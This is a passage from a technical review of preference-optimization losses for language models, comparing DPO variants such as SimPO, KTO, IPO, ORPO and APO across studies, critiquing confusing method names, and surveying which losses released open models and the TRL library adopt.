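In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the variants are useful. They sorted more than ten losses into seven components and added the components to DPO one at a time. Each time, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on pairs of its own answers ranked by a reward model. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the change in win rate, in points, averaged across the raw and length-controlled rates from both judges.

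| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared link function | −1.21 | – |
| SFT term | – | −2.26 |

Contextual scaling gives more weight to pairs on which the reference policy is more certain of its next tokens. Rejection sampling changes how the training pairs are selected. The mixed reference policy is a compromise between DPO and SimPO:

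−log σ( βa − αβa_ref − (1 − α)γ )

Here a is the preferred response's lead in average log-probability per token under the policy, and a_ref is its lead under the reference. Setting α = 1 gives length-normalized DPO, and α = 0 gives SimPO. Zhao and colleagues report that a value in between worked better than either.

Only length normalization helped much by itself. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, mostly because answers became about 10% shorter while the raw win rate stayed almost the same. Some components also worked differently together. The mixed reference policy did almost nothing for plain DPO but added 1.6 points once length normalization was in place, whereas rejection sampling went from neutral to harmful. Tests of single changes therefore can't predict how a combination will perform.

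RainbowPO combines length normalization, the mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, compared with 41.9% for the initial DPO model. About 1 point of the gain came from changing the length of the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of any loss function. Tuning the settings of plain DPO raised its score to 43.7%, a gain three-quarters as large as the one from length normalization. SimPO reached 48.4% after similar tuning.

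Zhao and colleagues were developing their own method, RainbowPO, and used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose its parts and to report its success, so the comparison is not neutral. RainbowPO's lead over SimPO also depends on training time. It was 0.1 points after one pass over the data and 3.3 points after three.

### Performance on a new domain

The other comparisons mostly test models on prompts like those they trained on. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, instead trained models in one domain and tested them in another. One of their three experiments goes from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The judge, GPT-5-nano, compares each summary with a human one. They also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning. The results for an 8-billion-parameter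 Llama model that saw only Reddit data in training were:

| Method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 0.35 |

In the comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO, PPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but GRPO did much worse than DPO on Reddit, the training domain. GRPO's performance therefore dropped less from Reddit to news because it was lower on Reddit, not because it did better on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude instead that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain and that GRPO prevents this. Someone choosing between DPO and GRPO would lose almost nothing on news by taking DPO.

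Data from the new domain mattered much more than the loss. A 70-billion-parameter model summarized news articles, and its summaries were used as the preferred responses and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO won between 78.5% and 83.0% of comparisons on news. SFT on the preferred summaries won 83.4%, so preference training did no better than imitation. Diversity also fell, to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT and the offline losses, 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a single template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% for the model trained on Reddit data.

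In the safety experiment, the choice of loss mattered more, at least for one model. After SFT on the teacher's answers, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave safe responses to 95.6% of prompts about violence. Further training with DPO on the same kind of data lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

The settings could explain some of these differences, because Karouzos and colleagues fixed them without a search. They used a learning rate of 1e-5 for DPO and 8e-7 for KTO, about a twelfth as high, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO. The high rate may have hurt DPO's safety results, and the low rate may have limited KTO's performance on summaries.

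### Where the comparisons agree

No study both properly tuned every loss and repeated its training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned their losses but trained each configuration once, while Li repeated the runs but didn't tune. A difference is therefore more credible if it has the same sign across studies with different weaknesses. The table shows how many points above or below DPO four variants scored in the studies already discussed and in Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper.

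| Study and test | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 chat | −4.7 | −7.2 | +4.4 | −11.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 chat, one pass | −3.2 | −2.3 | +10.0 | −15.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | +1.4 | – | +0.8 | +1.4 (no SFT term) |
| Spangher and colleagues, summarization | 0 | −12 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | −18 | −10 | – | – |
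| Karouzos and colleagues, Reddit summaries | – | −8.8 | – | −28.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, GSM8K, Qwen 7B | −0.6 | – | −4.0 | +0.1 (no SFT term) |
| Li, GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | +2.6 | +0.7 | −11.5 | +4.1 |
| Li, GSM8K, Qwen 7B, flexible rule | −1.9 | −2.5 | −4.0 | – |

KTO trails DPO in every test that relies on a judge model. This fits the pairwise advantage that Gorbatovski and colleagues found in chat, although some of these studies gave KTO unsuitable settings and Spangher and colleagues gave DPO fresh data. On GSM8K, however, KTO was slightly ahead in Li's smaller model and far ahead in the two variant papers that trained on UltraFeedback. Pointwise losses may therefore be worse than pairwise losses for general chat but not for mathematics. None of these studies tests pointwise losses on single verdicts, the kind of data KTO was designed for.

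IPO's ranking relative to DPO varies between studies. This would be expected if the link function itself makes little difference and the result depends on β, the learning rate and chance. Tang and colleagues' results with six link functions also support this explanation.

SimPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and trails on GSM8K. The size of its lead depends heavily on how well DPO is tuned. Zhao and colleagues found a lead of 10 points after one pass over the data, but only 4.8 after they trained DPO for three passes with better settings. Length normalization probably accounts for part of the remaining advantage. It was the only component that clearly helped DPO when added alone, and Tülu 3 was also trained with it. The benefit seems specific to chat, however, since DPO and IPO, which sum log-probabilities, did as well as SimPO and ORPO on the mathematics tests.

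An SFT term hurts performance on chat but helps on arithmetic. Both Gorbatovski et al. and Zhao et al. found that it lowered chat scores, and ORPO in its original form did badly on every test of chat or summarization in the table. On GSM8K, however, ORPO came first among both Li's 20 losses and the nine in the SimPO paper. Imitating a correct solution probably helps more with arithmetic than imitating a good answer helps with open-ended conversation.

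The effect of scale is less clear. With the same training data, Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger differences between pairwise and pointwise losses in their bigger models, for both chat and mathematics. A comparison on a small model can therefore miss a difference that appears in a larger one. The complete reversal Li found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how answers are parsed in the test.

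Online methods often did well, but switching to one changes the training data as well as the loss. In Li's experiments, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO, but used several times as much training compute. At 0.5 billion parameters, the same version scored 1.5 points below DPO. Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap between PPO and DPO when both methods used the same preference data. Online variants can also fail badly without tuning. Two other versions of GRPO in Li's study scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, a far wider spread than among the 20 offline losses.

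## What the names do

Comparing results across studies assumes that a name stands for the same loss in each. This was nearly true of the results for IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, although Gorbatovski and colleagues ran ORPO without its SFT term. Many other names refer to more than one loss. At least four methods are called APO, and at least four others are called RPO.

### What a name is good for

A short name fits into a table column or a search box. A reader who searches for "SimPO" finds its formula, its code and the papers that tested it. Searching for a description such as "length-averaged loss without a reference" works less well because writers would phrase it differently.

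Names also connect papers to code. In the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face lists papers with the settings that reproduce them. Its recipe for GSPO, the relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, uses the ordinary GRPO configuration with one option changed from tokens to sequences. The recipe also includes settings suited to the change, such as clipping limits of 3e-4 and 4e-4, and Hugging Face cites the section of the paper they come from. Hugging Face warns that the change matters only when the policy has changed since it generated the answers. Someone who knows only the name GSPO can therefore find out what is new about it. TRL has more than 75 post-training methods, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), so such an index is hard to do without.

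### Five names written out

Most names don't indicate which part of the loss changed:

| Name | What the name refers to | Change to the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | The identity function, from the derivation | Squared loss with a finite target gap |
| SimPO | Simplicity | No reference policy, log-probabilities averaged per token, a fixed margin |
| R-DPO | Regularization | A charge for the difference in length |
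| ORPO | The odds ratio | Log-odds instead of log-ratios, no reference policy, an added SFT term |
| IRPO | The unknown "implicit" policy behind the preferred responses | No reference policy, a margin for each pair from a discriminator |

Jang and colleagues themselves describe IRPO in much the same way, as SimPO with a learned margin in place of the fixed one. Descriptions like this show that some methods are closely related. R-DPO, IRPO and ODPO all shift the argument of the logistic loss by an amount that differs from pair to pair. ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), bases the amount on how much better the preferred response scored. A researcher with a new idea for setting margins pair by pair would need to find all three methods, but their acronyms would not help with the search.

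Plain descriptions have limits too. SLIME has three terms and eight settings, so an accurate description would be nearly as long as the formula. A description also leaves out the values of the settings, and SimPO with β = 0.1 trains very differently from SimPO with β = 2. A subtitle can supply part of what the name omits. *RePO* (2025) is subtitled *Understanding Preference Learning Through ReLU-Based Optimization*, and ReLU is the function max(0, z), so a reader can guess that the loss is a kind of hinge.

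### One name, several methods

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that labels encourage. In *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904), Edward Thorndike warned of the "jingle" fallacy, assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), Truman Kelley added the opposite "jangle" fallacy, assuming that two things differ because their names do. Kelley's example was intelligence and school achievement, whose separate tests measured largely the same thing.

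Preference optimization invites jingle errors because so many of its names are one letter followed by "PO". Only 26 such names exist. If researchers picked the letter at random, seven methods would be enough for a 59% chance that at least two shared a name. In practice some letters are far more popular than others, which makes collisions likelier still. The following names have more than one meaning:

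- GPO: For Tang and colleagues (2024), this is Generalized Preference Optimization, a family of losses. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) it is General Preference Optimization, which repeatedly reweights a policy according to how strongly each response is preferred to the policy's current output. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for a method that trains image generators on ranked groups of images. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, subtitled *Learning from Critical Steps to Improve LLM Reasoning*, use it for Guided Pivotal Optimization. Their method finds the reasoning step that most improves the chance of a right answer, generates new continuations from there and trains on them with an existing method such as PPO or DPO.
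- RPO: *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) compares responses to different prompts as well as to the same one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes Regularized Preference Optimization, which adds an SFT term to DPO. Sun and colleagues (2025) use the name for Reward-aware Preference Optimization. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) changes the data, reversing the constraints in an instruction that the preferred response fails to meet.
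- TPO: *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) trains on three ranked responses to each prompt. *TPO* (2024), subtitled *Aligning Large Language Models with Multi-branch & Multi-step Preference Trees*, learns from branching chains of reasoning. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) involves no training at all, since the model improves each answer by responding to written criticism.
- IPO: Besides the squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, there is *IPO* (2025), subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier*. It uses a language model's probabilities to label the pairs and then trains with DPO, so a model "trained with IPO" in this sense has never used the IPO loss.
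- IRPO: Jang and colleagues' Implicit Policy Regularized Preference Optimization (2026) has the same initials as *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), by Pang and colleagues, which repeats rounds of DPO with an SFT term.
- CPO: This usually means Contrastive Preference Optimization. In the 2025 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, it also refers to a method that builds pairs from the chosen and discarded branches of a search through reasoning steps.
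- GRPO: *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) has the same initials as the much better-known Group Relative Policy Optimization.

Including the four meanings of APO, eight names refer to 23 methods. Several of these methods are not losses, so counting acronyms that end in "PO" is a poor way to count losses.

Names that differ only in capitalization add to the confusion, because search engines generally ignore case. *ROPO* (2024) stands for Robust Preference Optimization, while RoPO, from *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), restricts training to rotations of the model's weights.

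Specialists also make mistakes with references. *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval* (2025) trains with "Regularized Preference Optimization" but credits it to Pang and colleagues, whose method has another name. The formula divides the SFT term by length, as theirs does, so the reference may be right and only the name wrong. Yu and colleagues cite ORPO and KTO, which come from different papers, under the same reference number. These mistakes don't affect either paper's results, but they could send a reader to the wrong source.

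### APO in three studies

Three of the studies that compare preference losses include APO, and they give it incompatible labels. Gaikwad's Opal classifies it as an online method equivalent to DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues classify APO-Zero as an offline, pointwise loss. Li's study, which used the OXRL framework, lists APO under "data augmentation".

Only Gorbatovski and colleagues make clear which method they mean. They print the formula and cite D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who introduced it in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). Li probably means the same paper, because another of Li's tables expands APO as "Anchored preference", but Li's reference list doesn't include it. Even then, it is unclear which loss Li means, since the paper proposes both APO-zero and APO-down. The difference matters because the right choice depends on the data. D'Oosterlinck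 and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Raising the probability of those responses could make the Llama model worse.

The label "data augmentation" fits neither loss. It is more likely a misclassification than a reference to the other half of the paper, where contrastive revisions create better pairs by making small changes to existing responses. Li also puts SPPO, EXO and ODPO in this category, and none of them is data augmentation.

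Either Gaikwad means a different method or Opal's verdict is wrong. The anchored losses are offline, and APO-zero is not equivalent to DPO. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses are +20 and −10 in one pair, and −10 and −40 in another. The gap is 30 in both pairs, so DPO gives each a loss of 0.049. APO-zero gives the first a loss of 0.39 and the second 0.75, because it penalizes the fall in the preferred response's probability in the second pair.

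The most likely candidate for APO is the method in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). It runs DPO in rounds and adds momentum, which carries each round's change further in the same direction. Its experiments use DPO's loss within each round, which would explain the claim of equivalence. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) also uses new responses from the policy, but it trains a reward model and the language model against each other, which is a much bigger departure from DPO. Adaptive Preference Optimization, from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), appeared after the year Gaikwad gives. Gaikwad neither defines nor cites APO, so the match with the accelerated method is an inference.

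The three studies therefore cover at least two methods. Most likely, two cover the anchored method and one covers the accelerated method. A reader who assumed that all three covered the same method would conclude that a loss equivalent to DPO scored 3.6 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

### Checking OXRL's labels

Li's paper also describes other losses differently from the documentation for its own code, oxRL. The paper describes EXO as "Exponentiated gradient" and ODPO as "Online DPO", but cites no source for either. The documentation expands the names as Efficient Exact Optimization and Offset DPO, which match the original papers.

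EXO comes from *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues. It trains the policy to match the optimal policy by minimizing a KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one DPO implies. The documentation calls EXO "closed-form", which is misleading because training uses gradient descent. The documentation also mentions a "learned offset" in ODPO, but Amini and colleagues calculate the offset from the two responses' scores.

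The labels for methods with "alpha" or "robust" in their names are just as unreliable:

| Name in Li's paper | Paper's description | Documentation's description | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | Efficient exact optimization | Matches the optimal policy using a reverse KL divergence |
| ODPO | Online DPO | DPO with a learned offset | DPO with an offset calculated from scores |
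| AlphaPO | Alpha-divergence | SimPO with a nonlinear reward | SimPO with a nonlinear reward |
| RDPO | Robust divergence penalty | "Robust DPO" with length regularization | If R-DPO, a penalty on length |
| RobustDPO | Distributionally robust DPO | A loss resistant to outliers | If rDPO, a correction for reversed labels |

AlphaPO (*AlphaPO: Reward Shape Matters for LLM Alignment*, 2025) changes how a response's probability becomes a reward. AlphaDPO (*α-DPO: Adaptive Reward Margin is What Direct Preference Optimization Needs*, 2024) adjusts the reward margin for each pair. The documentation also uses the name "AlphaDPO", but describes it as DPO with an alpha-divergence, which would be a third method.

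R-DPO comes from Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), and rDPO comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Distributionally robust DPO is a third method, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), and has its own entry in the documentation, DRDPO. "RDPO" could refer to either of the first two, since it is R-DPO without the hyphen and rDPO in capitals.

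The mistakes in Li's paper may be confined to the labels, since the code could still implement the right formulas. For instance, the documentation lists Online DPO separately, so the loss that scored 48.4% as "ODPO" was probably the offset version. But the labels weaken Li's conclusion that no category of modification does systematically better than the others. The paper files a length penalty under "alternative divergence" and three losses under "data augmentation" along with SPPO. Because these categories don't group similar modifications, a real difference between kinds of loss might not show up.

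### Several names, one method

DPO with an SFT term is the clearest case of a jangle. It is Regularized Preference Optimization in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and DPNLL in oxRL's documentation, while the Llama 3 team simply called it DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* writes its version of APO as

α · L_DPO + (1 − α) · L_SFT

Dividing the loss by α gives L_DPO + ((1 − α)/α) · L_SFT, so with α fixed at 0.8 this is DPO with an SFT coefficient of 0.25. The new part is that α changes during training. The loss is close to SFT at first, when the preferred responses have low probabilities, and moves toward DPO as those probabilities rise.

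Treating these as separate inventions would hide that several groups have tested nearly the same idea. Still, their settings may not be interchangeable. The preferred response in the earlier example had 200 tokens and a log-probability of −240, so its SFT term is 240 if the code sums over tokens and 1.2 if it averages over them. The same coefficient would therefore have 200 times the effect in the version that sums.

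Aliases can also inflate a count. OXRL's 51 algorithms correspond to the 51 rows in its documentation, but the documentation describes two of them, RLHF and RLAIF, as aliases of a third, SGRPO (its standard version of GRPO). That leaves at most 49 different algorithms. The same page puts TRL's count at about 12, while Hugging Face puts it at more than 75. The two counts may date from different times, but they are very unlikely to follow the same rules.

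### What is known about the incentives

The best measurements of acronyms in science come from outside machine learning. In *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (2020), Barnett and Doubleday searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts from a mainly biomedical database. Between 1950 and 2019, acronyms in titles rose from 0.7 to 2.4 per 100 words. Of the 1.1 million different acronyms they found, 79% appeared fewer than ten times. Researchers had used 94% of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations at least once. These figures show that most acronyms never catch on and that collisions are hard to avoid, but they don't measure how often acronyms confuse readers or whether a name brings a paper more citations.

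The papers on RoPO, Reverse Preference Optimization, Regularized Preference Optimization, tree-based TPO and the accelerated APO all report better results than DPO or its iterative version. This agreement is weak evidence that the methods are better. In the earlier example, a loss no better than DPO appeared to win 95% of the time because it had 20 tries and DPO had one. If the results were independent, there would be about a 78% chance that five such losses would all appear to win.

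The most prominent number in a paper can be its most favorable one. Jang and colleagues report in their introduction that IRPO beats methods with equally few settings by up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is its lead over DPO in raw win rate on the Mistral chat model, 38.1% to 22.7%. Under length control, the lead in the same experiment is 2.7 points, and on the Mistral base model IRPO is 2.2 points behind DPO. The paper's results table includes all these scores, but the introduction gives only the largest difference.

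A method keeps getting attention once it is part of a standard comparison. All eight of the losses that Meng and colleagues compared with DPO in 2024 reappear in Jang and colleagues' 2026 table, which adds only two others. The eight include RRHF and SLiC-HF, which did poorly in the 2024 comparison. Reusing the same baselines makes papers easier to compare, but it also means that a method can continue to be cited whether or not it works well. This doesn't show that having a name helps, since every method in the table has one.

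A common explanation for the number of named variants is that reviewers want novelty and top scores, so researchers present small changes as new methods. Later papers must then cite these methods and compare against them, while a finding that a change made no difference gets no name and little credit. Each step is plausible, but none of the evidence above measures how much it contributes. Citation counts alone couldn't show whether a name helps, because better methods may attract both more citations and more memorable names. Researchers could test the effect on reviewers directly by sending them the same manuscript with and without a name for the method.

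Lipton and Steinhardt made a broader version of this argument in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Two of the problems they describe fit the preference literature well. One is failing to identify where an improvement comes from, as when researchers credit a new design for gains that are due to tuning. The other is misusing language, including giving established technical terms new meanings. They speculate that rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers and poor incentives are to blame. Their evidence consists of examples, which show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

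Some evidence suggests otherwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues improved ORPO and ASFT by adding β but explicitly declined to present the results as new methods. Their comparison appeared at ICML, a leading conference in the field, and Spangher and colleagues' comparison appeared in the industry track of EMNLP, another leading conference. Critical comparisons can therefore get published, though two examples can't show whether they are harder to publish than papers with a new loss.

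Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a more dependable route in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They argue that peer review inevitably lets some flawed papers through and that conferences have no reliable way to correct the record afterwards. The track would give critical work a respected venue, with reviewing rules designed for it. They include a sample critique of a paper that ICLR, another leading conference, had selected for a talk in 2025.

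For preference losses, such a track could publish a careful rerun of a variant against a well-tuned DPO baseline, even if the only finding was that the variant's advantage had disappeared. Reviewers would have to check critiques as strictly as the original claims. For example, Li's apparent refutation of SimPO came from runs with an unsuitable β.

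## What has accumulated, and what other fields did

The case for the variants is that they added some true results to the literature, whereas a good critique only removes a false one. Most variants began with a specific complaint about DPO, and several of those complaints have held up better than the loss functions proposed alongside them. Variants also extended preference training to unpaired data and to setups without a reference model.

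### Three faults in DPO

The best-supported complaint is that length alone can widen the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, because DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, in good and bad responses alike. A preferred response of 200 tokens then has a log-ratio of +10, and a rejected one of 100 tokens has +5. The gap is 5, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length reduces the gap to zero.

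R-DPO and SimPO both addressed length bias in 2024. Hugging Face traces the version of length-normalized DPO now in common use to an ablation in SimPO's appendix, where Meng and colleagues kept DPO's reference policy and added only the division by length. In RainbowPO's component test, length normalization was the only change that clearly helped DPO by itself, which is the strongest evidence for the fix. Some of the credit belongs to Dubois and colleagues, who exposed the same weakness through their work on evaluation.

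The second complaint, now standard knowledge, is that training can make preferred responses less likely. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the TRL library, states that DPO typically widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses by making rejected ones less likely, not by making preferred ones more likely. TRL also logs the two log-probabilities separately, so users can see them fall.

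Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. For responses sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is

E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is never positive. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, their log-ratios must therefore average below zero as soon as the policy moves. With a KL divergence of 15 and an average gap of 20, the preferred responses average −5 and the rejected ones −25. A decline is therefore no proof of damage. What matters is which other responses gain the lost probability.

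Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a case where probability shifted to harmful responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to preference pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and removing such pairs reduced it. The variants drew attention to falling likelihood, but this remedy changes the data rather than the loss. Lambert still considers the problem's practical impact poorly understood.

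The third complaint, from IPO, is that DPO pushes without limit on preferences that look unanimous. The mathematical argument remains sound, but IPO's squared loss has shown no consistent advantage in controlled comparisons. Developers limit overfitting in other ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of that name, shows performance rising with more preference training up to a point and then falling, so the model's developers tuned the number of preference pairs as well as the learning rate. This confirms that overtraining does harm, but not that unanimous-looking labels are the cause.

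### Training without pairs or a reference

KTO's contribution is the easiest to verify, because KTO can learn from a single thumbs up or down and DPO can't. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for the method in TRL, recommends weighting unbalanced data so that the ratio of the good examples' total weight to the bad examples' is between 1:1 and 4:3. With 900 good responses and 100 bad ones, each bad response should count between 6.75 and 9 times as much as a good one.

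How well KTO works on such data is less certain, because the controlled comparisons converted preference pairs into single labels instead of collecting real ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues came closest to real single-label data when they kept only one response per prompt. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that training doesn't strictly minimize KTO's stated loss because of how it treats the gradients of certain factors, and that this could interfere with convergence.

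The case for losses without a reference policy is weaker, since there are other ways to save the memory that a reference policy uses. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization*, SimPO can never safely be run to convergence and needs special care to avoid overfitting.

*ECHO* (2026) studies vocabulary collapse, in which a trained model concentrates on a few tokens. It finds that standard DPO and SimPO recipes produce a milder form of the same internal shift, between 4 and 25 times smaller than in runs that collapse. One experiment trained SimPO from the public SFT model that Meng and colleagues had used, with their settings. The SFT model's average negative log-likelihood for the trained model's output rose from 1.35 to 3.86 per token, which means that the probability it gave a typical token fell from 0.26 for output sampled before training to 0.02 for output sampled afterwards. The experiment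 made at least three passes over 15,700 pairs, and repeating a small dataset may have increased the drift.

### What released models use

A second test of a variant is whether developers use it in models they release. The table covers a non-exhaustive selection of six open models from 2025 and 2026 whose developers describe an offline preference stage.

| Model | Developer | Year | Preference loss |
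|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | 2025 | SimPER |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2025 | APO (Anchored Preference Optimization) |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 2025 | QRPO |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Allen Institute for AI | 2026 | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 |
| Instella-MoE | AMD | 2026 | DPO |

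SimPER has no reference policy or β. It maximizes p(y_w) − p(y_l), where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization) is pointwise. It fits each response's log-ratio to a target based on how the response's reward ranks among the rewards of responses from the reference policy.

Half of the six models therefore use a named variant, which suggests that some developers need them. But none uses IPO, KTO, SimPO or ORPO, the four losses that researchers compare with DPO most often. Adoption is also weaker evidence when a developer uses its own method. EPFL researchers developed QRPO before EPFL helped to build Apertus, and NVIDIA developed RPO and used it for its Nemotron-4 340B model in 2024. SmolLM3's use of APO is better evidence, because a different group invented the method.

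Many strong open models skip this stage. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 papers, both from 2025, describe reinforcement learning with GRPO and no offline preference loss. Closed laboratories publish little about their methods. OpenAI began offering DPO to customers for fine-tuning in December 2024, but that doesn't show how it trains its own models, and how Anthropic and Google train theirs is also unclear. Any count of adoption therefore leaves out the strongest models.

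The Allen Institute reused length-normalized DPO from Tülu 3 and kept β fixed at 5 while tuning Olmo 3. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the same loss and β. This value isn't directly comparable to DPO's usual 0.1 because it applies to a per-token average. When both responses have |y| tokens, the loss equals ordinary DPO with β = 5/|y|, which is 0.025 for 200 tokens and 0.0005 for a reasoning trace of 10,000.

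The Olmo team tried to improve its model by changing the training data. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The same traces became useful when the team paired each with a much worse one from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO. This follows the principle of delta learning, that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

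Later results show how much depends on details other than the loss:

- *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on pairs from single combinations of a strong and a weak model. Five combinations raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, while an existing dataset with more varied sources raised it by 3.18. The combination that Olmo 3 used gained only 0.17, although the model here was much smaller.
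- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO to Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. The first attempt left the model less accurate than after SFT. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and its developers had left on the mechanisms that balance the load between them. DPO helped after they turned these off.

Olmo's reinforcement learning stage also shows how developers use named variants in practice. Its developers used the names to find possible changes, but adopted the parts one at a time. They started from GRPO and added DAPO's looser limit, question filter and averaging of the loss over all tokens in a batch, along with Dr. GRPO's way of computing advantages. They tried other changes and left out those that gave no consistent improvement. In a later version of one experiment, they stopped masking answers cut off for length,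 another DAPO component, because the masking made training less stable.

### How software absorbs a variant

Software has gone through the same sorting. NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3* records that a 2024 release of TRL added support for five named methods to its DPO trainer: SPPO, Robust DPO, TR-DPO, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization and NCA. By August 2026, three of the five were values of a single setting, `loss_type`. TR-DPO was a switch that updates the reference policy, and Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization was a weighted sum of two existing losses.

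The `loss_type` setting had 15 values by then. Two were plain DPO and SFT, and the other 13 covered 11 methods, since APO and AOT (Alignment via Optimal Transport) had two versions each. Users can combine several losses in a weighted sum. The table shows the status of the main variants at that time.

| Methods | Place in TRL, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| IPO, SLiC's hinge, EXO, NCA, rDPO, SPPO, AOT, APO, DiscoPOP, length-normalized DPO, paired BCO | Values of `loss_type` in the DPO trainer |
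| Regularized Preference Optimization, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization | DPO plus SFT, with weights |
| TR-DPO, WPO | Switches in the DPO trainer |
| KTO | Own trainer, stable |
| ORPO, CPO, Triple Preference Optimization, unpaired BCO | Own trainers, experimental |
| SimPO, AlphaPO | Values of `loss_type` in the experimental CPO trainer |

(BCO, or Binary Classifier Optimization, trains the model's implicit reward to separate good responses from bad ones.)

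KTO was recently promoted from experimental status in Hugging Face's *TRL* library, though a June 2026 list of the library's trainers still marks it as experimental, along with BCO, CPO and ORPO. When Hugging Face released version 1.0 in March, it explained that promotion depends on how heavily people use a method relative to the work of maintaining it. KTO's promotion is therefore evidence of demand or of easier maintenance, but not of better results than DPO.

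Some options have disappeared. TRL removed an early paired version of KTO from the DPO trainer, and version 0.29 removed a separate setting for the SFT term in Regularized Preference Optimization. The weighted sum replaces that setting. Axolotl, a training tool built on TRL, has deprecated IPO as a separate method and now treats it as a setting of DPO. Other libraries never added many variants. Of the eight that Hugging Face's own comparison sets against TRL, two support only DPO, two support DPO and a few others, and four have no ready-made preference losses.

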